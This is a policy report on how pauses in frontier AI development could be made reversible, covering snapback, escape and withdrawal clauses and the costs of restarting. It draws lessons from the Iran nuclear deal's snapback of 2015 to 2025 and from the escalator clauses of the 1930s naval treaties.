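# Snapback clauses and standby capacity: how AI restraint can be made reversible

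## What it means for restraint to be reversible

Frontier AI means the few most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. In this report, restraint means deliberately pausing, delaying or capping frontier AI work that one could otherwise do. For example, a company that decides not to train a larger model is showing restraint only if it has the chips to train one. Defection means continuing or resuming restricted work while others hold back.

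Much of the debate in 2026 is about slowing AI development, which supporters call "pacing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports pacing, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anyone who proposes restraint has to address that worry, and one response is to make the restraint reversible, so that a party that finds it is being overtaken can resume development.

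### How much there is to lose

Pretraining, in which a large model learns from a large body of data, comes first and has traditionally used the most compute. In post-training, developers then use feedback and practice tasks to make the model useful. Inference is running the finished model to serve users or do work. Developers earn their money from inference, so a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but it loses customers when a rival releases a better one.

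A developer that pauses may soon lose its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported Amodei's view that the leading US companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He is an interested party, but outside measurements of the gap with China are fairly close to his estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, reported a gap of six to seven months between two recent models and suggested that it might widen to nine.

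There is less evidence on the gap between US companies, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" when it held back one model from February to June.

A percentage gap between models' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores on that scale rise, so headlines suggesting that China is hardly behind conflict with the estimates in months less than they seem to. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best US and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in the same month, scored 144.6, a difference of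 under 5%. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7.4 points are worth about six months. On a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the leading US model scores 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware.

Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models arrive in steps, so the measured gap depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the next model above it, the next below it or a smooth trend. For example, Epoch AI puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months and 8 index points behind closed models since January 2026, but 8 points at the usual pace would be nearly seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two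 months to the US lead measured by release dates, because American companies often use their best models internally long before release.

The leading US developers are probably within a few months of each other, and the best Chinese models are perhaps six to nine months behind. With gaps that small, even a short pause seems likely to put a developer behind its rivals. Anthropic said in June 2026 that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Appeals for a voluntary pause have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

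States face the same problem with a different rival. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer, so it is unclear how much of that lead could be given up by slowing down.

### Three questions inside one word

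"Reversible" runs together three questions, and an arrangement can do well on one and badly on the others.

Whether a party may resume depends on the law and on what it has promised. A company that pauses alone is usually bound only by its reputation, and it decides for itself when to resume. An agreement has to be more explicit. Felstead quotes Anthropic's list of what a credible pause must specify: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. He also writes that, for American companies, a court might treat a formal pause among competitors as an illegal agreement to restrict output. The features that would make the pause hold, such as verification and consequences for defection, would also help to prove that the agreement existed. A statute ordering developers to stop would largely remove this antitrust problem, but a company could then resume only when the statute allowed it.

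To resume, a party needs people, compute, data and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). People are probably the easiest of these to lose, since rivals are always hiring, and those who leave take knowledge that nobody has written down. A company with long contracts is more likely to keep its compute. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a short pause would not leave it without chips, though it would have to keep paying for them. Data may even get cheaper during a pause. ChinaTalk notes that vendors often sell specialised datasets and training environments for far less some months after their first sale. A developer can store weights and use them later, but if a rival steals them during the pause, the developer loses much of its reason to resume, even though it still can.

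Returning to full speed after a pause does not restore a developer's old position. If a rival pulled ahead during the pause and the two then advance at the same pace, the gap stays open. Falling behind can also affect revenue quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers disappointing by its standards and links to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. He also mentions seasonal demand as a possible cause, and no one has shown that a pause was to blame. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that customers notice relative quality within a few months. Staff who have moved to a competitor may not come back.

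A state could be free to leave a treaty but no longer have a working training cluster. A company could still have its whole team but be forbidden to resume work. A company with both permission and capacity could resume on schedule and find that its largest customers have signed with someone else.

### Clauses, hedges and clocks

The clauses in the table below deal with permission to resume, while the hedges deal with the ability to resume. The last two terms measure time. All the examples are invented.

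| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback | A clause that restores an earlier state automatically after a complaint, unless a positive decision stops it | Four developers cap their training runs; one complains that another broke the cap, and the cap lapses in 30 days unless the four vote to keep it |
| Escape clause | A clause that lets a party loosen its own obligation when a stated condition holds, such as a rival's build-up | A company promises not to train above a certain scale unless a competitor does so first |
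| Withdrawal clause | A clause that lets a party leave an agreement altogether, usually after a notice period | A state leaves an AI treaty after giving six months' notice |
| Capacity hedge | Any measure that preserves the ability to resume restricted work, such as retained staff, running hardware or a convertible design | A paused developer goes on renewing the lease on its training cluster |
| Warm capacity | People and machines kept in working order, so that they can return to frontier training quickly | The pretraining team trains small, permitted models on the cluster every week |
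| Restart time | The time from the decision to resume until work runs at its former pace | A developer decides to resume on 1 March and reaches its old pace on 29 March, a restart time of four weeks |
| Breakout time | The time a party would need, from its permitted position, to reach the capability an agreement is meant to prevent | A state that may use its chips only for inference would need five months to train a forbidden model |

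A snapback differs from the other two clauses in what happens if no one acts. A withdrawal clause keeps the restraint in place until a party leaves, whereas a snapback restores the previous state if no one acts after a party complains. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for the return of United Nations sanctions. An AI agreement could restore the freedom to train, or export controls that one government had lifted in exchange for another's restraint.

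Restart time and breakout time are easy to confuse because the same people and machines often determine both. Each party wants its own restart time to be short in case the agreement fails, and every other party's breakout time to be long so that there is time to notice cheating and respond. A cluster that is ready to train again next week gives its owner a short restart time, but also a short breakout time.

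### What a six-week pause costs

The loss from a pause follows from a simple sum:

position lost = rival's progress during the pause and the restart − own progress from work that continued

Suppose that developer A leads developer B by 12 weeks, measured in weeks of progress at the frontier's normal pace. A stops pretraining for six weeks, the length of the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. It then needs two more weeks to return to its former pace, and suppose for simplicity that its pretraining makes no progress in that time. Over those eight weeks, B makes eight weeks of progress, while A's continued post-training and research improve its models by the equivalent of three weeks of normal progress. A's lead therefore shrinks by 8 − 3 = 5 weeks, from 12 weeks to seven.

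Now suppose A let its team disperse, so the restart takes ten weeks. The pause lasts no longer than before, but B gains 16 weeks, A loses 13, and A ends up a week behind. For short pauses, restart time can matter more than the length of the pause.

The work that continues could be worth more than three weeks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining will use only about 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, compared with 55% for post-training. A pause on pretraining alone would therefore leave most of the machines in use. The benefit is limited, because nobody can post-train a new base model before it exists, and improving the old one presumably brings diminishing returns.

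The rival's progress also depends partly on the leader's. A follower learns from the leader, for instance through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the American advantage in compute, about 16 to one, should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. If B owed half its progress to following A, and A gave it nothing new to follow, B would gain four weeks instead of eight and A would lose only one week. This dependence is why ChinaTalk's article concludes that slowing down endangers the US lead less than many people think. The argument is much weaker for a close domestic competitor that does its own frontier research, and even a follower can keep advancing for a while by learning from what the leader has already released.

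A developer that pauses falls further behind when its rivals are progressing faster. According to WPXI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If that holds for its rivals too, they now improve about twice as much in six weeks as they did a year earlier. A rival that uses its newest models for research may pull away faster the longer the pause lasts.

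Outsiders would struggle to use public scores to check a developer's claim that a pause set it back badly, or not at all. Five weeks of progress at 14 points a year is about 1.3 points on Epoch's index, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.2 alone is more than 8 points wide.

### The trouble with a cheap exit

In the example, a team on the payroll and a running cluster cut the loss from 13 weeks to five. A developer that expects to lose five weeks is more likely to try a pause than one that expects to lose 13. But the same team and cluster let it give up the pause after one bad quarter, and a rival who knows it could be training again within two weeks has less reason to believe it will hold back. Similarly, a snapback clause protects each party from being the only one left keeping its word, but it also gives any party with a complaint, honest or not, a way to end the restraint for everybody.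 The question for each of the following cases is whether reversibility did more to encourage restraint or to make it easier to abandon.

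## The Iran nuclear deal's snapback, 2015 to 2025

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the European Union and six powers: Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran would limit its nuclear work, mostly for ten to 15 years, and the other side would lift sanctions that had cut Iran off from much of world trade and finance. Each side was giving up something it might want back. For Iran, this was machines and uranium it had spent years accumulating. The powers were giving up sanctions that the UN Security Council had passed between 2006 and 2010 and might never pass again, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

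In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, explains that members of the group of six wanted to prevent any permanent member of the UN Security Council from blocking the return of sanctions. They put the snapback clause into the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal. For its own protection, Iran relied on a right to stop meeting its commitments and on the equipment it kept.

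### How the reversed vote works

Iran had to act first. The old sanctions resolutions lapsed only when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had taken a list of physical steps, which it did on 16 January 2016. From then on, paragraphs 10 to 13 of Resolution 2231 set out how the sanctions could return:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments.
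2. Any member of the Council may then put forward a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the complaining state reports within those 30 days that the issue has gone away, the relief continues.
5. Otherwise, unless the Council has adopted the draft, six old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

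Imposing sanctions normally takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, but under snapback it is keeping the sanctions relief that requires this. A permanent member with a complaint can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the draft resolution to continue the relief, while a Russian or Chinese veto would not help Iran. Germany has no veto, but it could also complain, and the sanctions would return if seven members declined to support the draft. The Council can still "decide otherwise", but only through another resolution that a permanent member could veto.

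The resolution doesn't define "significant non-performance", and the complaining state only has to believe that it has occurred, not prove it. The deal sets out a slower route. A joint commission of the participants has 15 days to settle a dispute, foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board have another 15, and the commission then has five days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. With the Council's 30 days added, the full route takes 65 days. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a complaining state is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust this process before it goes to the Council, but paragraph 11 of the resolution has no such condition.

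Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 gives limited protection to companies that had gone back into Iran. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the sanctions returned, provided those contracts are consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions. Read literally, the last condition leaves little protection for business that the old sanctions would have forbidden.

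The snapback clause would also lapse, with the rest of the resolution, on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The Council would then end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Neither would happen, under paragraph 9, if the old sanctions had already returned.

### What Iran kept in hand

Iran had no snapback of its own. The resolution lists Iran as a participant, so it could in principle have complained to the Council, but the only result would have been sanctions on Iran. If the United States broke its commitments, no vote could restore the trade Iran lost.

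The deal in effect allowed Iran to resume the nuclear work it had agreed to limit. Paragraph 26 records Iran's position that it would treat a return of American sanctions, or new nuclear-related ones, as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 37 records the same position on UN sanctions, and paragraph 36 gives any participant the right to stop performing after an unresolved complaint. In practice these provisions worked as an escape clause, because Iran could loosen its obligations by degrees and still call itself a party to the deal. The other participants could also withdraw their concessions in part, but the UN sanctions could only return all at once.

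How much this permission was worth depended on what Iran still owned. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, to a few per cent for power reactors and about 90% for bombs. In its original nuclear use, breakout time is the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not counting the work of building it (some proposed AI agreements borrow the idea as a target). Roughly,

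breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ rate at which the centrifuges do it

The deal made the first quantity larger and the second smaller. Iran could keep 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, the IR-1, for enrichment at its Natanz plant, and another 1,044 at the underground Fordow plant that it could not use to enrich uranium. It had to remove and store the rest. The deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium.

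These measures differed a great deal in how hard they were to undo.

| What Iran had | What happened to it under the deal | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus centrifuges | Iran put them into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring | Reinstalling them |
| 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow | Two groups were to spin without uranium; four stood idle | Feeding them uranium again |
| Enriched uranium above the cap | Iran sent it abroad or diluted it | Enriching a new stock |
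| Core vessel of the Arak reactor | Iran removed it and filled its openings with concrete | Building a new one |
| Skill with advanced centrifuges | Iran went on testing small numbers of newer models | Nothing, since the engineers never stopped |

Only the Arak reactor's vessel was left unusable. The reactor's original design would have produced plutonium, the other route to a bomb, and the deal replaced it with one that would not make weapons-grade plutonium. The stored centrifuges kept uranium enrichment capacity in reserve. They sat in a hall at Natanz, and Iran could use the surplus IR-1s to replace broken ones. From the end of the eighth year, the deal also let Iran build agreed numbers of two advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, though without rotors and with the machines kept in monitored storage.

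Iran would hardly have agreed to destroy all its centrifuges in exchange for sanctions relief that a later American president could withdraw, so the other participants accepted a shorter breakout time than they would have had if the centrifuges were destroyed.

### How fast Iran rebuilt

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Davenport says in the Just Security interview that Iran was complying at the time. But Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* describes Iran as largely keeping to the main limits in the deal's first two years while pushing against them and sometimes exceeding them. Neither source describes early breaches comparable to the later ones.

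Iran initially kept to its commitments after the American withdrawal, but from 2019 it stopped meeting some of them. Davenport told Just Security that Iran's violations since then had brought it technically to the threshold of nuclear weapons.

By June 2025 Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to an IAEA figure reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). Uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The machines and skills Iran had kept presumably helped it build this stockpile within six years of its first breaches.

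For six years after Iran's first breaches, none of the remaining participants completed a snapback, probably in part because the penalty was too large for the early breaches. Iran had said it would stop carrying out its commitments if UN sanctions returned, so a complaint about a few extra kilograms of uranium could have ended the deal and its inspections. The threat had also lost much of its force because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the business that the deal permitted, leaving Iran little sanctions relief to lose. This type of snapback deters a party only while that party still benefits from the agreement.

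### The American attempt of August 2020

The United States was the first state to invoke the clause, although it had already left the deal. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020, and the Trump administration wanted to keep it. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lodged a complaint with the UN Security Council and said this had started the 30-day countdown to snapback, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

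The United States based its argument on the text of Resolution 2231, which names it as a participant in paragraph 10 and has no provision for removing a state that leaves the deal. Almost everyone else held that a state could not abandon an agreement and keep using its enforcement clause. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), 13 of the 15 members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to the Council's president to oppose the move. The Europeans opposed it even though, as The Iran Primer notes, they too were worried about Iran buying arms.

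Indonesia held the presidency that month. Its ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, said that without a consensus he was "not in the position to take further action". Niger took over in September and kept to that decision.

The United States argued that this refusal made no difference, because the sanctions would return automatically if the complaint was valid and the Council adopted no resolution. In practice the relief continued, so the Europeans could still restore the sanctions five years later. The clause had removed the veto but did not specify who decides whether a complaint is valid. The president was supposed to put forward a draft once a participant complained. A president who did not accept that the complainant was a participant could therefore decline, and the resolution named nobody to overrule him.

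### The European trigger of August 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The resolution containing the snapback was due to expire in October. Because the process took 30 days, a complaint had to reach the Council by about mid-September for sanctions to return before then.

Britain, France and Germany first offered to extend the snapback for six months if Iran would resume talks, meet its inspection obligations and account for its highly enriched uranium. Talks in Geneva on 25 August produced no agreement, and three days later the three countries filed their complaint. Davenport (2025) reports in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that they left the offer open during the 30 days. In an interview with Just Security, she expressed some sympathy with their choice. The Council was unlikely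 to put new pressure on Iran once the clause lapsed, unless Iran openly moved to build a weapon. But Iran might retaliate if they used the clause, and it had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Iran made some concessions under the deadline. It let inspectors back into its power plant at Bushehr, and on 9 September its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement with the IAEA in Cairo to restart cooperation. The Europeans judged this insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. According to Davenport, the Europeans said Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer, while Araghchi suggested that he had made progress with France on an extension and that the United States had then refused to approve it. The public record doesn't show which account is right.

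CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reported that South Korea, as president of the Council, put forward the draft to continue the relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the 19 September vote as four in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, including South Korea's. The draft fell five votes short, so the reversed veto did not decide the outcome. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026 and lost by the same count.

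The sanctions were due to return at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, or 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). Accounts therefore give both dates. The restored resolutions cover arms, missiles and frozen assets. They also require Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment, which is stricter than anything in the deal. Davenport expected little economic effect because the American sanctions were already broad.

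### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

After the vote of 26 September, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. At the same meeting, Araghchi called the attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void".

Russia said that the three European states had lost their right to complain through their own "chronic violations" of the deal, and China traced the whole crisis to the American withdrawal. According to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, both also hold that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. Britain replied that the text required only a notification from a participant.

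The Europeans have the better case on the wording. The objection to the American attempt in 2020 was that the United States had left the deal, and the Europeans never had. Paragraph 9 also cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. Their opponents have a stronger argument when they complain of unfairness, because the United States broke the deal first but only Iran faced a penalty under the clause.

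Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have stopped the UN from monitoring them. The reversed vote applied only to the sanctions' return. Monitoring depends on a sanctions committee and a panel of experts, which fall under the Council's ordinary rules. In March 2026 the United States told the Council that the two countries were blocking the committee's work, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Even holding that debate required a vote, which passed 11 to two. By September the committee still had no chair. Diplomats said that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel, and on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of its mandate, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports. Britain insisted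 that the sanctions still bound every member state. That may be right in law, but the Council depends on governments to carry out its decisions and now has no panel to report on those that don't.

Iran did not carry out its threat to leave the NPT, a step President Masoud Pezeshkian ruled out in September 2025. But it said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, and on 20 November 2025 it told the IAEA that the arrangement was over, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, starting a new war. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but by November talks on new nuclear limits had not properly started.

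On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The agency still could not say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Its report of 13 November put the unverified stock at 440.9 kilograms, along with 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect; the strikes of June 2025 had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing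 Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The snapback does not explain all of this. Iran shut the inspectors out after the bombing of June 2025, more than two months before the Europeans complained. But the return of sanctions did help end an arrangement that might have let them back in, though nobody can know whether Iran would have honoured it.

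### How far the precedent carries

Paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231 declares that the deal sets no precedent for any other state or for principles of international law. Lawyers therefore can't cite it as a rule, but others can still copy its design.

Defenders of the snapback clause can argue that it helped make the deal possible. Without some guarantee that sanctions could return, governments that distrusted Iran would have found it much harder to lift them. Russia and China agreed in advance to give up their vetoes on a matter they cared about, and the Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously. When three of the governments that distrusted Iran used the clause, the process followed the timetable in the text despite determined opposition from Russia and China. The threat of restored sanctions also got inspectors into one plant and led Iran to sign an agreement in Cairo. An assessment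 by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), written soon after the deal, listed two of these strengths, which were the deadlines that kept disputes from dragging on and the power of any single permanent member to ensure that sanctions returned.

Critics base their main argument on the same assessment. If the dispute process ended without a settlement, the conflict might escalate and the agreement might end, since Iran had said that it would stop performing once sanctions returned. A clause like that is hard to use for anything short of a total breakdown. Iran could raise its uranium enrichment from 3.67% to 60% in stages, and at each stage its opponents had to decide whether responding to that step was worth losing the rest of the agreement. They waited until the clause was about to expire, by which time Iran had a stock of enriched uranium that France described as sufficient for several weapons.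 Critics can add that the clause punished only Iran's defection. The United States committed the first major defection, and the deal offered Iran no remedy except to defect as well.

 Nobody can rerun 2015 without the clause. Still, it seems to have done more to get the restraint started than to keep it going.

Snapback gave the Europeans back a set of penalties on Iran, but not the longer warning the deal had once provided, because sanctions cannot remove uranium or erase what engineers have learned. Iran, which had held back its own work, recovered its position by resuming enrichment, without using the clause. Both points matter for anyone copying the design for AI.

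A developer that stops training because its rivals have promised to stop is closer to Iran's position than to Europe's. If a rival cheats, a snapback could not return the lost weeks, and the waiting period would add to them. With a 30-day clock and the two-week restart from the earlier example, the rival would gain more than six weeks of progress, plus the time it took to detect the cheating. A 30-day wait was tolerable for sanctions because they work over years. A clause covering training runs would probably have to let the injured party resume at once and argue afterwards, which would also make false complaints more tempting.

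The 2020 attempt suggests an easier fix, which is for the agreement to state whether a party that has left, or has itself broken the terms, may still file a complaint, and to name someone to decide disputes about this. Resolution 2231 did neither, and the Council's president ended up settling the question by declining to act. Monitoring needs the same protection as the snapback trigger. If the inspectors' mandate must be renewed under ordinary voting rules, a party that loses the argument over the snapback can still block the monitoring that would make it effective.

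The expiry date is harder to judge. Iran cared a great deal about closing the Council's file, so it might have rejected a deal with a permanent snapback. But the date forced the Europeans to decide whether to trigger snapback two months after a bombing campaign, when Iran and the United States were barely talking and inspectors could not check what Iran had left. An automatic extension while talks continued would have eased that pressure, but it would also have given the Europeans a reason to prolong the talks without settling anything.

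## Naval treaties that let parties build if a rival did

The naval treaties of the 1930s let governments loosen their limits by degrees, whereas UN sanctions under the Iran deal could return only all at once. If a country outside the treaty built more or bigger warships, members could do the same and still keep the rest of the treaty. People at the time called these provisions escalator clauses, but in the terms used here they are escape clauses.

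### What the three treaties limited

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. It limited each new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and to guns with a 16-inch bore. It also stopped most battleship building for ten years and capped each navy's total, with Britain and the United States equal and Japan at three-fifths of their level. If any party gave notice of withdrawal, the treaty would end for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty was due to lapse at the end of 1936.

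The same five countries signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* in London on 22 April 1930. It extended the break in battleship building to the end of 1936. Part III, which capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. The United States and Britain could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, for example, and Japan could have 105,500.

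Only the United States, France, Britain, three British dominions and India signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 25 March 1936, usually called the Second London treaty. Japan had walked out of the conference. Norman Davis, head of the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that the treaty had two "regrettable but unavoidable omissions". Japan and Italy had not signed, and the treaty no longer limited total tonnage. It still limited the size and guns of individual ships, and required each government to announce its building programme every year and describe each ship four months before laying the keel. It was to run until the end of 1942.

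### How the clauses worked

| Clause | What set it off | What a party could then do | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 (1930) | New building by a country outside Part III that, in a party's own opinion, affected its security | Exceed its tonnage by an amount it specified, after which the other two could add in proportion | None |
| Gun rule in Article 4 (1936) | Any Washington signatory failing to accept a 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 | Mount guns of up to 16 inches | None |
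| Article 25 (1936) | A non-party authorising, building or acquiring a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns as far as its security required | Three months |
| Article 26 (1936) | Any other change of circumstances that, in a party's opinion, affected its security | Change its announced building programme for that year | Three months |

Article 25 had the most detailed procedure. A party that wanted to depart from the limits had to tell the others exactly how and why. All the parties then had to consult, aiming to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, each party was free to depart without the others' approval, unless they had agreed otherwise.

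Under Article 26, building by another party within the limits did not count as a change of circumstances, which ruled out one obvious pretext. The gun rule resembled a snapback because it automatically restored the older 16-inch limit, but a date triggered it and no complaint was needed.

### Keeping old destroyers, 1936

Britain invoked Article 21 on 15 July 1936. It wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap by the end of the year. The United States announced that it would "very reluctantly" do the same, and Japan followed, according to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936). Japan's proportionate share was its destroyer quota divided by Britain's, times the British increase:

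105,500 ÷ 150,000 × 40,000 ≈ 28,000 tons

Japan proposed to take 15,598 tons of this as submarines and 11,059 as destroyers (Papers Past, *OLD NAVAL VESSELS*). But Article 21 allowed the others to add only in the category the first party had named, which was destroyers. In December Japan prepared to invoke the clause separately for submarines. The US State Department welcomed this and said it did not question Japan's right to be the "sole judge" of its own needs. The same month Britain considered using the article again to keep five old cruisers, and the navy minister told Parliament that Washington had no objection (Hansard, 1936).

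The three governments therefore adjusted their limits without any accusation of a breach. But this was an easy test, because they were keeping old ships rather than building new ones, and Part III was about to expire anyway. The American correspondence alone ran from April to the end of December, according to the US State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*, although the article required no waiting period.

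### Japan and the 14-inch limit

Britain had pressed for the 14-inch limit, largely to save money. The US Navy disliked it but agreed in October 1935, provided that every Washington signatory did too, according to History of War's *North Carolina class battleships*. By January 1937 Japan was almost the only holdout. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a telegram to Tokyo from US Secretary of State Cordell Hull, gives Britain's list of the governments that had accepted, which included France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union (with an exception for two Soviet ships).

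Britain put the question to Japan on 18 January. Japan replied that it opposed limits on the type of ship without limits on numbers, and promised a definite answer in a week or a little more (Hull, 1937). Japan said no on 27 March, five days before the deadline (Hansard, 1937). When a member of Parliament suggested that this made the treaty's value "practically nil", Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, said he "would not at all assume that".

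The United States delayed using its new freedom. On 4 June, Hull asked that the Washington powers be consulted again about a 14-inch gun limit (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). He wanted replies before 21 June because President Roosevelt had to choose the guns for two new battleships. Britain, France and Italy reportedly answered favourably, but Japan did not (Papers Past's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit*). By mid-July the Americans had announced 16-inch guns.

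### Turrets that could be exchanged

A heavy gun turret rotates on an armoured cylinder, the barbette, which is built deep into the hull, so a navy cannot easily change the guns once the hull is designed. The American designers avoided this problem with the two ships of the North Carolina class. History of War describes a design in which each turret could carry either four 14-inch guns or three 16-inch guns. Each ship had three turrets, so it could carry 12 of the smaller guns or nine of the larger. Planning began in 1935, according to Naval Gazing's *The North Carolina Class* (2019), and the final choice came about two years later. The first keel was laid in October 1937.

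Britain had less time. It laid the keels of its first two new battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the break in building ended. The Admiralty hoped to give 16-inch guns to the three ships of the 1937 programme. But, as Matthew Wright explains in an article for the naval history site Navy General Board, it had to order their main guns by late 1936, months before Japan had to answer. All five ships got 14-inch guns.

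The National Interest's *Why Japan Feared the Battleship USS Washington* blames the early British order on "a fit of irrational exuberance". That seems unfair. Heavy guns were the slowest part of a battleship to make, and in January 1936 Britain had approved a schedule of ten new battleships by 1940–41. Waiting for Japan would have delayed ships it thought it needed. In March 1937 the Wanganui Chronicle's *NAVAL GUN LIMITATION* reported British officials' view that the new 14-inch gun was so good that Britain would keep it whatever Japan decided, but the guns already on order explain that choice at least as well.

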